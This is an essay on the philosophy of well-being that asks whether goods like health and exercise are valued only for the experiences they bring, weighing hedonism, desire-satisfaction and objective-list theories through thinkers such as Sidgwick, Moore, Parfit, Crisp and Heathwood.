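# Whether Health, Exercise and Other Goods Are Valued Only for the Experiences They Bring, and What This Means for Theories of Well-Being

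## What it means to value something only for the experience it brings

In philosophy, a person's well-being is what is good for her in itself. It makes her life go well for her, rather than making it morally admirable or useful to other people. Health, knowledge and achievement seem to be obvious parts of well-being, but when people explain why they want these things, they often mention feelings such as energy, enjoyment or relief from pain. Philosophers disagree about whether such goods matter to a life only through the experiences they bring. The answer affects another popular idea, that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants.

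Suppose a woman runs four mornings a week. When a friend asks why, she says she wants to keep fit. The friend asks why she wants to be fit, and she says that when she is fit she sleeps properly, climbs stairs without panting and generally feels well. If the friend then asks why she wants to feel well, she will probably look puzzled and reply that feeling well is just good.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) has nearly the same chain, running from exercise to health, and gives a reason why such chains must end. If one thing gets its goodness from a second, and the second from a third, then eventually something must be good without getting its goodness from anything else. (A few philosophers deny this, including Monroe Beardsley, who argued that all value derives from something else.) But the argument does not settle where the chain ends. The speaker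 in the encyclopedia's example may stop at health and say that being healthy just is a good way to be. The runner went one step further, and the dispute is over whether she needed to. Mill pointed out in *Utilitarianism* (1863) that a doctor can show that medicine is good by showing that it leads to health, but that nobody can show in the same way that health is good.

A thing has final value if it is valuable for its own sake, and instrumental value if it is valuable because of what it brings about or prevents. Hooker, in *The Elements of Well-Being*, gives money, medicine and sleep as examples of things with merely instrumental value, but many other things have both kinds. The definition includes prevention because an aspirin that does nothing but stop a headache is still worth taking, and much of what running does for the runner is also preventive.

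The value in question is also value *for someone*. A villain's excellent health is good for him, even if everyone else has reason to regret it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that giving to charity may be morally good, and good for the recipients, but that whether it is good for the giver is an open question.

By her own description, the runner treats fitness as having only instrumental value, as a means to an experience. Valuing a thing only because of something else it leads to can be called "indirect valuation", though this is not an established term in the literature.

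### Four claims in one sentence

"We value health only for how it makes us feel" sounds like one claim. It can express at least four, and people slide between them. Said of the runner, they are:

- She wants fitness only as a means to feeling well. (A claim about what she desires.)
- She came to want fitness because running felt good. (A claim about how she got the desire.)
- Fitness benefits her only through the feelings it brings. (A claim about what is good for her.)
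- How she feels is what tells us whether her fitness is doing her any good. (A claim about evidence.)

None of these claims follows from the one before it without a further assumption. Suppose she now wants fitness only for the feeling. Her desire could still have begun for another reason. For example, a doctor may have frightened her about her blood pressure, and she may have run for two years out of fear before the feeling became her reason. To infer the origin of her desire from what she wants now, we would have to assume that desires keep their original object, but their objects often change.

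The inference fails in the other direction for the same reason. In *A Distinction in Value*, Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) consider the objection that admirers value a dress that belonged to Princess Diana merely as a means, because it connects them to someone they idolise. They reply that the wish for a connection may be part of what *causes* people to value the dress without being what they value it *for*. Someone who idolises Diana does not merely find the dress useful. Likewise, pleasant mornings may have caused the runner to care about fitness, but she may now care about fitness itself. Mill held a similar view of virtue, which he thought is not originally part of what people seek as an end but can become part of it.

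Even if good feelings did train her to want fitness, fitness might still benefit her in other ways. To rule this out, we would have to assume that a thing can do us no good beyond whatever first drew us to it, which is hard to believe. For example, a child who learns to read in order to earn gold stars also benefits from reading in ways that have nothing to do with the stars.

A more tempting argument for the claim about her good is based on what she wants now rather than on the history. It needs the premise that nothing benefits a person except what she wants for its own sake. Some readers take Jeremy Bentham, the founder of classical utilitarianism, to have argued roughly this way, from psychological hedonism (the claim that people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and the absence of their own pain) to the conclusion that pleasure is what is good for them. The premise about benefit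 may be true, but it is a substantial claim about well-being, and an opponent will want an argument for it. If it is false, the runner could be right about her own motives and still underrate what fitness does for her.

Hooker tests claims about benefit without asking what anyone wants. We imagine two possible lives for the same person, as alike as possible except that one contains more of the candidate good. We then ask whether that life is better for her and, if so, whether the best explanation is the extra good itself or something else that came with it. For the runner, we would imagine two lives that feel the same throughout, in one of which her heart and lungs are in better order. Many people will find it hard to say that the fitter life is better for her. It is also hard to keep imagining that the two lives feel the same, since in the real world a stronger heart sooner or later affects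 how a person feels.

The step to the claim about evidence requires the further premises that she notices her feelings, remembers them accurately and can foresee the later ones. Even if only feelings benefit her, her report of how she feels may be a poor guide to how well she is doing. Hooker describes pleasures and pains as things a person *can* discern by introspection, and adds that she may not actually discern them. A person can have a dull ache for months and notice it only when it stops. And some of what running does for her lies decades off, or consists in pains she will never have. She can learn little about those from how good she feels today.

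The claim about evidence can also be true when the claim about benefit is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a medical test whose results show that a patient is well. We are glad of the results because they indicate health, but nobody thinks the health is good because of the results. If the runner's energy in the morning is like a test result, she values the feeling because of the fitness, which reverses the explanation we started with. A fair amount of ordinary talk about "feeling healthy" can be understood this way, which is one reason not to infer a theory of well-being directly from what people say.

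### Parts and conditions

The runner may value running as a means to an experience or as an end. There are at least two other possibilities, and both are easy to mistake for valuing it as a means.

One is that running is part of the experience she enjoys. During the run, she enjoys the cold air, the effort and her own stride. This enjoyment is not a separate event that the run causes, as a pill might, although the glow in the shower afterwards is. If running is only a means, a harmless pill that produces an equally pleasant glow should suit her just as well and save her forty minutes, but if running is part of what she enjoys, the pill gives her something different. A hedonist can accept this and reply that the part she enjoys is the feel of running, not the physical movement of her legs.

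Mill claimed that happiness is the only thing desirable as an end. He defended this by arguing that music and health are parts of happiness, writing that "besides being means, they are a part of the end". But he describes health in that passage as an "exemption from pain", which is already a matter of how a person feels. So a sound heart that its owner never notices is not obviously a part of happiness in his sense, and it might still be only a means.

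The other possibility is that she values running for its own sake on condition that she enjoys it. Imagine she would give it up the day it stopped being fun. Most people would conclude that she runs for the fun. Korsgaard (1983), in *Two distinctions in goodness*, gives a reason for caution. Philosophers tend to run together two contrasts, one between things valued for their own sake and things valued for the sake of something else, the other between things that have their value in themselves and things that get it from some outside source. Anyone who merges the two will think that a thing whose goodness depends on its being pleasant must be a mere means to pleasure. Korsgaard thinks that it need not be. Her examples include beautifully enamelled frying pans, which a cook may prize for their own sakes, though only as long as they are useful for cooking. Usefulness there is the condition,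 and the pan is what the cook values. (This is also why "final value" is a safer term than the more common "intrinsic value", which suggests that the value must come from inside the thing.)

So answering "no" to "Would you still run if you didn't enjoy it?" doesn't show that someone values running only as a means to enjoyment. She would also answer "no" if she valued running itself on the condition that she enjoys it.

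People can make a similar mistake about benefit as about desire. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, describes how some people become hedonists. They consider knowledge, say, or the awareness of beauty, and ask whether it would be good for someone who neither enjoyed it nor wanted it to continue. They answer no, and conclude that all the value was in the enjoyment. Parfit objects that this assumes the value of a whole is just the sum of the values of its parts. Suppose a joyless run is worth 0 to a runner, the same amount of joy from a pill is worth 2, and a run she enjoys is worth 10. Taking away the joy lowers the value from 10 to 0, as the hedonist expects, but joy on its own is worth only 2, so most of the value came from the combination. Hybrid theories, on which certain goods benefit a person only when she also enjoys or wants them, are based on this idea. The example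 doesn't establish that any such theory is true, only that the hedonist's argument doesn't rule one out.

### Three theories, and two questions

The standard classification of theories of well-being also comes from Parfit, who divided them into three kinds.

Hedonism is the view that only pleasant experience is good in itself for a person, and only unpleasant experience is bad in itself. On this view, a runner's fitness is good for her exactly to the extent that it increases her pleasure or reduces her pain over her whole life.

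Desire-satisfaction theory is the view that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. She does not have to feel anything when she gets it, or even know that she has it. If the runner wants to finish a marathon in under four hours, and a faulty clock shows 3:58 when she really took 4:03, her desire is not satisfied, even though she is delighted and never finds out.

Objective-list theory is the view that several things, such as knowledge or friendship, are good for a person for their own sake, whether or not she wants or enjoys them. Pleasure is usually on the list.

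Not all list theorists include health on their lists. Hooker lists pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. Fletcher (2013), in *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being*, proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. William Frankena, a twentieth-century American moral philosopher, includes "health and strength" in a much longer list, but his list is of things good in themselves, not specifically things good for the person who has them. So a list theorist can agree with the runner that fitness is only a means, but will disagree that it is a means only to feelings, since fitness also helps people finish difficult projects and keep up with their friends.

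Fletcher also argues that the threefold division mixes answers to two questions: which things are good for us, and what makes them good. Adapting a distinction from the philosopher Roger Crisp, he calls theories that answer the first question enumerative and theories that answer the second explanatory. He compares this to morality, where the Ten Commandments list some wrong actions, while the divine command theory is an account of what makes any action wrong. In his scheme, hedonism and objective-list theory are both enumerative, and hedonism is a list with one item. Desire-satisfaction theory is explanatory. It contains no list, but we can use it to draw one up for a given person by finding out what she wants.

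Someone could object that desire theorists do have a list of goods, namely all and only the things that fulfil a person's desires. Fletcher answers that this adds nothing until we know what the person desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy allows that the same theory can be put in either form, as long as its defender says both which things are good and why. The labels don't seem to matter much, but even a hedonist needs to answer the two questions separately. Someone who holds that pleasure is the only good, but that it is good because it fulfils human nature, gives the hedonist's answer about what is good and a different answer about why.

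If everything the runner told her friend was true, the only thing she wants for its own sake is to feel well. A hedonist, a desire-satisfaction theorist and a list theorist can all accept this. The hedonist will say that feeling well is good for her because it is pleasant, and the desire-satisfaction theorist will say that it is good for her because she wants it. The list theorist will say that pleasure is on the list of things that are good for her, along with others that would benefit her whether or not she cared about them.

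Hedonists and desire theorists can disagree about whether pleasure is good for someone who does not want it. Fletcher's example is an ascetic who avoids pleasure because he fears it will corrupt his soul. If he feels pleasure anyway, the hedonist has to count it as good for him, but a desire theorist who goes by his settled wishes about his own life does not have to.

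## The hedonist case that only experience is good for us in itself

A hedonist about well-being can accept that the runner wants fitness for its own sake and still hold that fitness is good for her only because of the pleasure it brings and the pain it prevents. Hedonists have long noticed that some people enjoy life most when they aim at something other than enjoyment.

Most of the great hedonists of the past inferred hedonism about well-being from psychological hedonism. Heathwood (2013) writes in *Hedonism* that almost everyone, including hedonists, now rejects this argument. People seem to have many final desires besides pleasure, such as that their children be happy, or that they play a piano part just right. Even if they had none, the argument would undermine hedonism, because its premise linking what we want to what benefits us is itself a desire-satisfaction theory. Pleasure would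 then be good for us because we want it, and hedonism would no longer be the basic truth about well-being.

So hedonists need to argue about value directly. Hardly anyone denies that pleasure is good for the person who feels it, but hedonists must also show that nothing else is good for us in itself.

### Sidgwick's two arguments

The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick rejected the argument from motives and offered two others. In *Methods of Ethics*, he first concedes that people can want more than experiences. He describes a man who would rather know the truth than half-believe comfortable fictions, although he expects the truth to be more painful and to have no other effect. If this man later found out that what he took for the truth was false, he would think he had chosen badly, even though his experience at the time would have been exactly the same. So he wanted his mind to stand in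 a certain relation to the world, not just to have an experience. Sidgwick thinks the same is true of someone who prefers freedom and poverty to luxurious servitude.

Sidgwick asks us to separate such relations from the consciousness that accompanies and results from them, and then to reflect calmly on whether they are worth wanting. When he does this, they no longer seem to him desirable for their own sake, any more than a material object does when nobody is conscious of it. He thinks we can justify the importance we give to knowledge or freedom only by pointing to the happiness of beings who can feel.

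Sidgwick's other argument appeals to common sense. People seem to praise knowledge, beauty and freedom roughly in proportion to the happiness these produce. A science gets the most respect once it has produced practical benefits. Science with no apparent use still gets some, because curiosity is a pleasure and such research has often turned out to be useful, but people complain about the wasted effort. In the debate over vivisection in his day, both sides argued mainly about its consequences. We generally agree that even the pursuit of virtue has gone too far if it is so fanatical that everyone ends up less happy.

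Sidgwick admits that he cannot make this second argument "completely cogent", because several cultivated people think that knowledge and art are worth having apart from any pleasure. He also has to explain why people commonly dislike hedonism when someone states it openly. He suggests that the word "pleasure" makes people think of the coarser kinds, and that "happiness is the only good" sounds like advice to be selfish. He adds that many pleasures, including those of kindness, come only to people who care about something besides pleasure. These suggestions are reasonable, but they explain the dislike only if hedonism is right for other reasons, and an opponent can explain it more simply by saying that the common view is correct.

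The appeal to common sense is also hard to use for a theory of *well-being*, because Sidgwick was looking for the ultimate good of everyone taken together. When people honour a discovery that saved a million lives, they are honouring what it did for those million people. Whether understanding something made the discoverer's own life go better is a separate question. One could think that a useless proof benefits a mathematician just as much as a useful discovery benefits a chemist, and still think that the chemist should get the bigger grant. To support hedonism about well-being, we would need cases in which our view of how much a person benefits from knowledge varies with how much *she* enjoys it. There probably are such cases. Most of us would say that an amateur astronomer who loves his evenings at the telescope is better off than an equally knowledgeable one who is bored by them, but people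 who think pleasure is one of several goods would say this too.

### Moore's reply

G. E. Moore attacked both arguments. In *Hedonism*, the third chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), he grants for the sake of argument that common sense praises things in proportion to the pleasure they yield. This would show only that pleasure is a reliable sign of what is good, not that pleasure is all there is to being good, because whatever produces the most pleasure may also, as things are, produce the most of everything else worth having. Moore concedes that this would be a strange coincidence, and a hedonist can fairly say that hedonism explains it better.

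Moore is more convincing when he looks at the examples. They show only that people stop approving of something once they are sure it yields no happiness on balance, which is a much weaker claim than that there is a proportion. Happiness could be necessary for knowledge or freedom to be worth having without being the source of all their value, just as a car needs fuel to move but doesn't go faster with a fuller tank.

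Moore makes a similar complaint about the argument from reflection. Sidgwick takes the contemplation of beauty, removes the pleasure, finds nothing of value left, and concludes that the value was in the pleasure. Moore objects, as Parfit later did, that a whole can be worth more than the sum of its parts, and adds that Sidgwick never considered the pleasure alone. Moore asks us to imagine a consciousness of pleasure and nothing else, without even the awareness of being conscious. He is sure that nobody would find this very desirable in any quantity, whereas he thinks the enjoyment of something beautiful is very desirable.

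This thought experiment is hard to assess because we may not be able to imagine a pleasure with no warmth, tune or thought in it. We may instead picture a blank state and recoil from its unpleasant tedium. So although Moore has shown that Sidgwick's conclusion does not follow from his reflections, a hedonist need not accept that isolated pleasure is nearly worthless.

Moore's best-known example is less relevant here. He imagines two worlds that no one will ever see, one beautiful and the other a heap of filth, and holds that it is better for the beautiful one to exist. That may be true, but it isn't better *for* anyone, so a hedonist about well-being can agree.

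Sidgwick also challenged his opponents to say what common measure, if not happiness, people should use to decide whether to pursue truth or beauty, and how much pain either is worth. He looked for a systematic answer other than hedonism and found none that he could take seriously. Nelson (2020) gives a recent version of this thought in *A Defense of Basic Prudential Hedonism*, which defends a very austere theory on which all pleasures feel alike in some respect, and we can in principle calculate how good a life is by adding up its pleasures and subtracting its pains. Nelson argues that this theory is simpler than its rivals, but claims only that simplicity should decide between theories that are otherwise equally plausible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hedonism* makes a similar point, that being more unified makes a theory better in one respect, though perhaps not overall. However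 convenient a single measure would be, people choose between an interesting job and living near their parents without one, and they don't usually infer that one of the two must be worthless.

### A great novel and no pleasure

In the workshop draft *Hedonism Reconsidered*, Crisp (2003) begins by observing that the goods philosophers set against hedonism all involve experiences people tend to enjoy. A novelist usually enjoys at least some of the writing, and later enjoys having written the book. People who exercise the virtues or satisfy their curiosity tend to enjoy that too. So when we judge a life of achievement to be good, we may be responding to the enjoyment in it without noticing. Crisp also suggests an evolutionary explanation of why we prize accomplishment.

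Crisp tests whether goods such as accomplishment benefit us without enjoyment. He imagines R, whose life is as much as possible like that of a happy and accomplished woman, except that R feels no enjoyment and no suffering. She writes a great novel, has the virtues, makes scientific advances and runs her own life, perhaps all from duty. Crisp doubts that this life has any value for her. He also finds it hard to see how R could care about her own well-being, since caring about something involves feelings about how it fares.

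Heathwood says it can seem rather implausible that knowledge or friendship makes someone better off if she is utterly unimpressed by it. He traces this reaction to the idea that a benefit must engage, excite or in some way resonate with the person who receives it.

If Crisp is right that R's life is worth nothing to her, something is wrong with any theory on which achievement and knowledge benefit a person however she feels about them. But a hybrid theory, on which achievements benefit a person only when she enjoys them, also implies that R's achievements don't benefit her. R's case can't help us choose between hedonism and a hybrid theory, because her life contains no enjoyment. For that, we would need to compare two lives with the same amount of enjoyment, one full of novels and discoveries and the other spent on something trivial.

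I've granted Crisp's verdict too easily for some readers, perhaps.

Another woman might feel as little as R but spend her days looking at a wall. Parents who had to choose one of these lives for a daughter would probably choose R's, and not just for the sake of R's readers. If they are right, R's achievements have some value for her, and her life seems so bleak because of how much else is missing. A hedonist will reply that the parents are picturing R as quietly satisfied, even though she is described as feeling so little.

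Crisp considers the suggestion that appreciation and enjoyment benefit us as a whole. He says a hedonist can put "enjoyable appreciation of beauty" on the list of goods while insisting that only the enjoyment makes it good. He asks why appreciation, if it contributed something alongside enjoyment, couldn't also contribute on its own. But many things contribute only in combination. A key card and a code may open a door together when neither would open it alone. Hybrid theorists think appreciation and enjoyment work like this, and Crisp's question doesn't give them a reason to change their minds.

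### Whether a benefit has to be felt

A hedonist who wants to rule out hybrid theories needs a stronger principle. In *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, Bramble (2016) relies on the "experience requirement", the principle that something can benefit or harm a person only if it affects what her experiences are like. Suppose a hybrid theorist says that a singer benefits from pleasure together with real fame. If the singer loses her fame without finding out and feels just as pleased as before, the hybrid theory implies that the loss harms her, which the experience requirement rules out.

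Many people find the requirement obvious, and many others don't. For the doubters, Bramble has an argument:

1. If something could benefit or harm a person without affecting her experiences, it could do so after she is dead.
2. Nothing can benefit or harm a person after she is dead.
3. So nothing can benefit or harm a person without affecting her experiences.

Bramble supports the second premise with the examples of Van Gogh and Emily Dickinson, whose work was almost wholly unappreciated in their lifetimes and became very famous later. He says that if posthumous success could benefit them, their lives were not so unfortunate after all, yet we think they were. He admits that this isn't decisive, since posthumous benefits might exist but always be slight, though he can't think of a principled reason why they would always be slight. He supports the first premise by asking why it should matter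 whether a person is still alive if the benefit doesn't depend on her experiences.

The hybrid theorist can reply that fame benefits the singer only while she enjoys her career, so it can't benefit her once she is dead, because the dead don't enjoy anything. But while she is alive, whether her fame is real can still affect her well-being in a way she never feels. On this theory, the first premise of Bramble's argument is false. The argument may therefore be a problem for people who think that fame or success is good for us whether or not we enjoy it, but it doesn't weaken the singer example.

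Even if the experience requirement is true, hedonism doesn't immediately follow. Experientialism is the wider view that only conscious experience can affect well-being, and an experientialist can think that the value of some experiences goes beyond their pleasantness. Suppose two people hear the same string quartet and enjoy it equally, but one hears how the four parts fit together while the other hears a pleasant wash of sound. An experientialist can say that the first listener benefited more, without appealing to anything outside her experience. Bramble takes for granted that if benefits consist in changes to our experiences, they consist in changes to our pleasures and pains, which this experientialist denies.

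Sidgwick argued against such a view by considering the experience of knowing something. If we set aside both the feeling that normally goes with it and its relation to the truth, he says, what remains is a passing mental event that seems quite neutral in value. So when we value knowledge for something besides its pleasantness, we must be valuing its effects or its relation to the truth, and neither is part of the present experience.

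This works fairly well for knowledge, because a person who discovers that she was mistaken feels that she has lost more than an experience. It seems weaker for the quartet. Sidgwick would say that the trained listener values her experience because she believes it meets some objective standard of beauty. But she may have no view about standards and simply value hearing the music in that way. If so, Sidgwick's division leaves out something between pleasantness and objective relations.

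The runner may not enjoy the last hill of her run, which demands concentration and effort. A hedonist will count those minutes as good for her only if she enjoys them or if they lead to pleasure or prevent pain later. An experientialist can count the experience of effort itself as a good. Both will deny that a sound heart is good for her in itself when it makes no difference to her experience. So a good argument that fitness is valuable only for the experiences it brings might support experientialism without supporting hedonism. R's case is more useful to the hedonist, because R presumably has the experience of understanding her own discoveries. If her life is still worth nothing to her, then experiences of understanding don't benefit people who don't enjoy them, though they might be worth more than their pleasantness to people who do.

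### Knowing directly that pleasure is good

Some philosophers think that we have a special kind of evidence that pleasure is good. When the runner lowers her aching legs into a warm bath, she seems to be directly aware that the feeling is good, just as someone with toothache seems to be directly aware that the pain is bad. Nobody seems to be aware of the goodness of knowledge in this way. A hedonist might conclude that we know pleasure is good for us, but can at most suspect that anything else is.

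The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises several problems for arguments of this kind. One is that they may play on two senses of "quality", since a feeling can have a certain character without having value. Another is that a mental state can present something that isn't there. A fan can delight in what he thinks is a performance by his favourite musician when the man on stage is an impostor. Similarly, pleasure might present itself as good without being good.

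The hedonist may reply that feelings are a special case, because something that seems to hurt really does hurt. That is plausible, but the argument works only if the feeling also guarantees that hurting is *bad for* the person. An ascetic can agree that a bath feels wonderful while denying that it does him any good. Most of us think he is wrong, but we can't show this just by pointing out how the bath feels, since he agrees about that.

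A larger problem is that the argument supports only the part of hedonism that few people dispute. Direct awareness might show that pleasure is good, but it can't show that nothing else is. Someone who searches a field with a metal detector and finds gold shouldn't conclude that the field contains no diamonds. The hedonist could still say that we should believe only in goods we are directly aware of, but that is a demanding rule, and we would need a reason to accept it.

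### Two accounts of pleasure

The argument from direct awareness also relies on a view of what pleasure is. On a felt-quality account, an experience is pleasant because of what it is like to have it, whereas on an attitude account it is pleasant because the person having it likes it or wants it for how it feels.

The usual objection to the felt-quality account is that pleasures don't feel alike. Bramble quotes Fred Feldman, who compares the warm, drowsy pleasure of sunbathing with the cool, invigorating pleasure of a cold beer on a hot day, and finds no feeling that they share. Crisp accepted this objection in his 2003 draft and adopted preference hedonism, an attitude account that brings hedonism close to the desire-satisfaction theory. In the published version, *Hedonism Reconsidered* (2006), he instead defended the view that enjoyment has a special feeling tone. In *Reasons and the Good*,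 a review of Crisp's book of that name, Heathwood explains how this could be true of such different experiences. Red and blue look nothing alike, but both are colours, and the pleasures of sunbathing and of drinking lemonade may both be ways of feeling enjoyable. Bramble answers the objection differently, arguing that we are poor judges of our own feelings. A person may notice that she is tense only when someone massages her shoulders, so we might also miss a feeling that all pleasures share.

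Heathwood prefers the attitude account. One of his examples is a professional wine taster who no longer gets any pleasure from the wine after her hundredth taste, but who can still classify it correctly. The wine seems to taste the same to her as before, and what has changed is whether she likes it. Defenders of felt quality might say that the taste stays the same while some further feeling fades. They can also point out, as Bramble does, that the attitude account seems to get things backwards. We want a headache to stop because it hurts. It doesn't hurt because we want it to stop. (Philosophers even disagree about which account Sidgwick held. Heathwood reads him as an attitude theorist, whereas Crisp (2016), in *Rossian pluralism egoism and pleasure*, reads him as a feeling-tone theorist.)

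This disagreement matters because the arguments for hedonism depend on different accounts of pleasure. R's case is persuasive because she is indifferent to her achievements. But if pleasure is just one feeling among others, a person might be indifferent to it too, and it would then have no better claim to be good for her than R's novel has to be good for R. A hedonist who relies on R's case should therefore prefer the attitude account, on which nobody can be indifferent to her own pleasure. The experience requirement instead supports the felt-quality account. Bramble points out that, on an attitude account, a neutral sensation could become pleasant merely because the person came to want it. Her well-being would then rise with no change in what her experience was like, contrary to the requirement. The argument from direct awareness also fits better with the felt-quality account, since its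 claim is that we find the goodness in the feeling.

One could reply that wanting an experience has a feeling of its own. But then all pleasures may have a feeling in common, which would remove the main objection to the felt-quality account and with it the main reason for adopting the attitude account. Bramble admits that the feeling of wanting might vary with the experience wanted, so this objection isn't conclusive. Still, a hedonist can't simply add up the support from all three arguments.

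### Haydn and the oyster

Critics have long complained that hedonism is a philosophy fit for pigs. In Crisp's version of the complaint, you are a soul in heaven, and an angel offers you a choice between the life of the composer Joseph Haydn and the life of an oyster. Haydn will write wonderful music, have success and friends, enjoy himself a good deal and die at seventy-seven. The oyster will feel only a mild pleasure, like that of floating very drunk in a warm bath. You choose Haydn, and the angel then offers to make the oyster's life as long as you like.

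If we measure total pleasure by its intensity and duration, the oyster's total must eventually exceed Haydn's. Suppose Haydn gets 100 units of pleasure a year for 77 years, or 7,700 in all, and the oyster gets 1 unit a year. After 7,700 years their totals are equal, and from then on the oyster's is larger. Yet most people would still choose to be Haydn.

Plato's *Philebus* contains an older oyster example, in which Socrates describes a life of the greatest pleasures without memory, foresight or even the knowledge that one is pleased. Hedonists have a good answer to that case because, as Heathwood notes, people who can remember and look forward to their pleasures typically get much more pleasure. This answer doesn't work against the angel's offer, since extra years can make up for whatever pleasure the oyster misses.

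Mill thought that some pleasures are better in quality than others, and so more valuable than any amount of the lower kind. Critics reply that quality adds nothing new if the higher pleasures are better because they are more pleasant. If they are better for another reason, such as being nobler, critics argue that something besides pleasure matters and Mill has given up hedonism.

Crisp tries to avoid the dilemma by looking at how people compare enjoyments. Suppose a woman has just drunk a cold glass of lemonade and finished *Pride and Prejudice* for the first time. She may say that however long the lemonade went on, she would never enjoy it as much as she enjoyed the novel's wit and characterization. On Heathwood's reading of the 2006 book, Crisp takes this literally. He holds that Haydn's life contains more enjoyment *in total* than the oyster's, however long the oyster lives, so a hedonist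 can choose Haydn's life while counting only enjoyment.

Heathwood objects that if ordinary instances of the higher enjoyments contain more enjoyment than any amount of the lower ones, he will enjoy the next Mark Twain quotation he hears more than anyone has ever enjoyed a meal, a massage or a heroin high. Crisp even seems committed to saying that the quotation contains more enjoyment than all the great meals and massages in history put together. Perhaps no amount of lemonade is as *valuable* as a great novel, but the amount of enjoyment is supposed to be a psychological fact, and it is very hard to believe that one quotation contains so much. Heathwood thinks the woman with the lemonade is telling us how much the novel matters to her. If so, her answer doesn't support hedonism, because the hedonist needs her to be reporting how much she enjoyed it.

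Heathwood also points out that the oyster's life is unattractive both because its pleasures are low and because it is monotonous. We would be almost as reluctant to spend a million years enjoying the same witty line from Jane Austen, which anyone would count as a higher pleasure. Crisp's reply doesn't address the monotony. Bramble's defence of hedonism emphasises the diversity of a person's pleasures. This looks like a more promising way to explain what is wrong with the oyster's life, provided that a hedonist can say why diversity matters apart from the extra pleasure it usually brings.

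The other option is to accept that a long enough oyster life is better for the oyster than Haydn's life was for Haydn. A theory like Nelson's, which adds up pleasures of every kind, implies this if each year of floating adds the same amount. Defenders can say that nobody has a reliable intuition about any experience lasting ten thousand years. In his draft, Crisp accepts something similar about a creature that wants its oyster pleasures very intensely, and suggests that we resist this conclusion because we are relying on our own strong preference for a life like Haydn's.

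The case is also a problem for people who aren't hedonists, though this is less often noticed. Someone who thinks that knowledge, achievement and pleasure are all good for us, and that each extra year of mild pleasure adds the same amount of value, also has to accept that a long enough oyster life is better than Haydn's. She can avoid this by limiting the total value that mild pleasure can add, but she then has to explain why the ten-thousandth year of it is worth less than the first when it feels exactly the same.

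## The case that well-being is getting what we want

Someone who would rather be Haydn than the oyster, however long the oyster lives, can say that Haydn's life would be better for her because it is the one she wants. She doesn't need to compare how much enjoyment the two lives contain. Desire-satisfaction theorists give the same kind of explanation for everything that is good or bad for a person in itself.

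This idea had few defenders for most of its history. In Plato's *Gorgias*, Socrates' opponent Callicles says that living well means letting one's desires grow as large as possible and then satisfying them. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, says that the idea took hold in the twentieth century, perhaps most firmly among economists. A. C. Pigou, an early welfare economist, still thought that welfare consists of states of consciousness, but he could measure these only indirectly, through what people want and what they will pay for it. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and treated welfare as simply getting what one prefers.

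### Satisfaction without feeling satisfied

The marathon with the faulty clock showed that whether a desire is satisfied depends on the facts, not on what the person thinks. Parfit gives the example of an exile who badly wants her children to live good lives but can get no news of them. *A Defence of the Desire Theory of Well-being* (Mariqueo-Russell, 2023) explains that desire theories imply she is better off if her children flourish, even though this does not change what she believes or feels.

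Heathwood (2005) states the simplest version of the theory in *Desire-Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*. Each satisfied desire benefits a person by an amount equal to its strength, each frustrated desire harms her by an amount equal to its strength, and the value of her life is the total:

well-being = total strength of satisfied desires − total strength of frustrated desires

Suppose a man wants to hear his daughter's first concert (strength 9), to keep singing in his choir (4) and to have his brother speak to him again (7). He gets the first two but not the third, so his score is 9 + 4 − 7 = 6. Nobody can measure the strength of a real person's desires with any precision, but on this theory strong desires count for more than weak ones, and nothing else counts.

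This version also requires that a person still want a thing while he is getting it. Someone may long for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday, then dread it when the day comes. Jumping would apparently do him no good, however long he had wanted to. Heathwood notes that the case looks different if he will spend decades regretting that he didn't jump. Perhaps he should then force himself to do it, for the sake of his later desires about that day.

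### Why people find the theory attractive

Desire theories also draw support from the idea that a benefit must resonate with the person who receives it, the same idea that counted against the value of R's achievements. In the philosopher Peter Railton's version, whatever is good in itself for a person must be something she would find at least somewhat compelling or attractive if she were rational and aware. Mariqueo-Russell thinks the most prominent attraction of desire theories is probably that they can meet this "resonance requirement". Even *Life satisfaction and its discontents* (2025), which argues for giving up subjective theories of well-being, grants that they have strong intuitive appeal.

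Hedonists can meet the requirement too, provided that nobody is indifferent to their own pleasure. Desire theorists have the advantage when people care about more than how they feel, as did Sidgwick's truth-seeker, who preferred painful truths to comfortable fictions. Unlike Sidgwick, a desire theorist can say that knowing the truth is good for this man because he wants to know it. On this view, a neighbour who only wants to be comfortable may be better off with the fictions.

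The theory therefore allows very different lives to be good, and explains them all by a single principle. It can also explain why friendship and knowledge look like universal goods, since almost everyone wants them. Heathwood warns against confusing the point about different lives with a worse argument, that pleasure cannot be the only thing good for people because they also value privacy, freedom and the welfare of strangers. People may be right to value these things, but a hedonist about well-being can agree that they are valuable and deny only that they benefit the person who values them.

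Some other reasons for liking the theory are weaker. It appeals to liberals because it lets each person determine what a good life is for her. But a theory of well-being does not tell us when to interfere with anyone, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that even someone with a very élitist view of what is good for people can oppose all paternalism. Economists like the theory because choices seem to reveal preferences, which would make well-being measurable, but this is no evidence that the theory is true.

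### Why most defenders count only final desires

In an example of Heathwood's, a skier wants snow in the mountains only because she has planned a trip there. She has to cancel the trip, and the snow falls anyway. She gets what she wanted, but it does her no good. Cases like this lead most desire theorists to count only final desires, which are desires for things for their own sakes.

Counting only final desires also prevents a kind of double counting. Suppose Ana wants enjoyment for its own sake with a strength of 10, health as a means to enjoyment with a strength of 8, and a gym membership as a means to health with a strength of 6. She gets all three. If every desire counts, her score is 10 + 8 + 6 = 24. Ben wants enjoyment just as much and gets the same amount of it without the intermediate steps, so he scores 10. It would be absurd to conclude that Ana is more than twice as well off because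 she needed more steps to get the same enjoyment. She could also raise her score further by wanting and getting a bus pass to reach the gym. If only final desires count, Ana and Ben both score 10.

Counting every desire gives an even stranger result when Ana's plan fails. Suppose she gets the membership and the health but not the enjoyment. Her score is then 6 + 8 − 10 = 4, which is positive even though she missed the only thing she wanted for its own sake. If we count only final desires, her score is −10.

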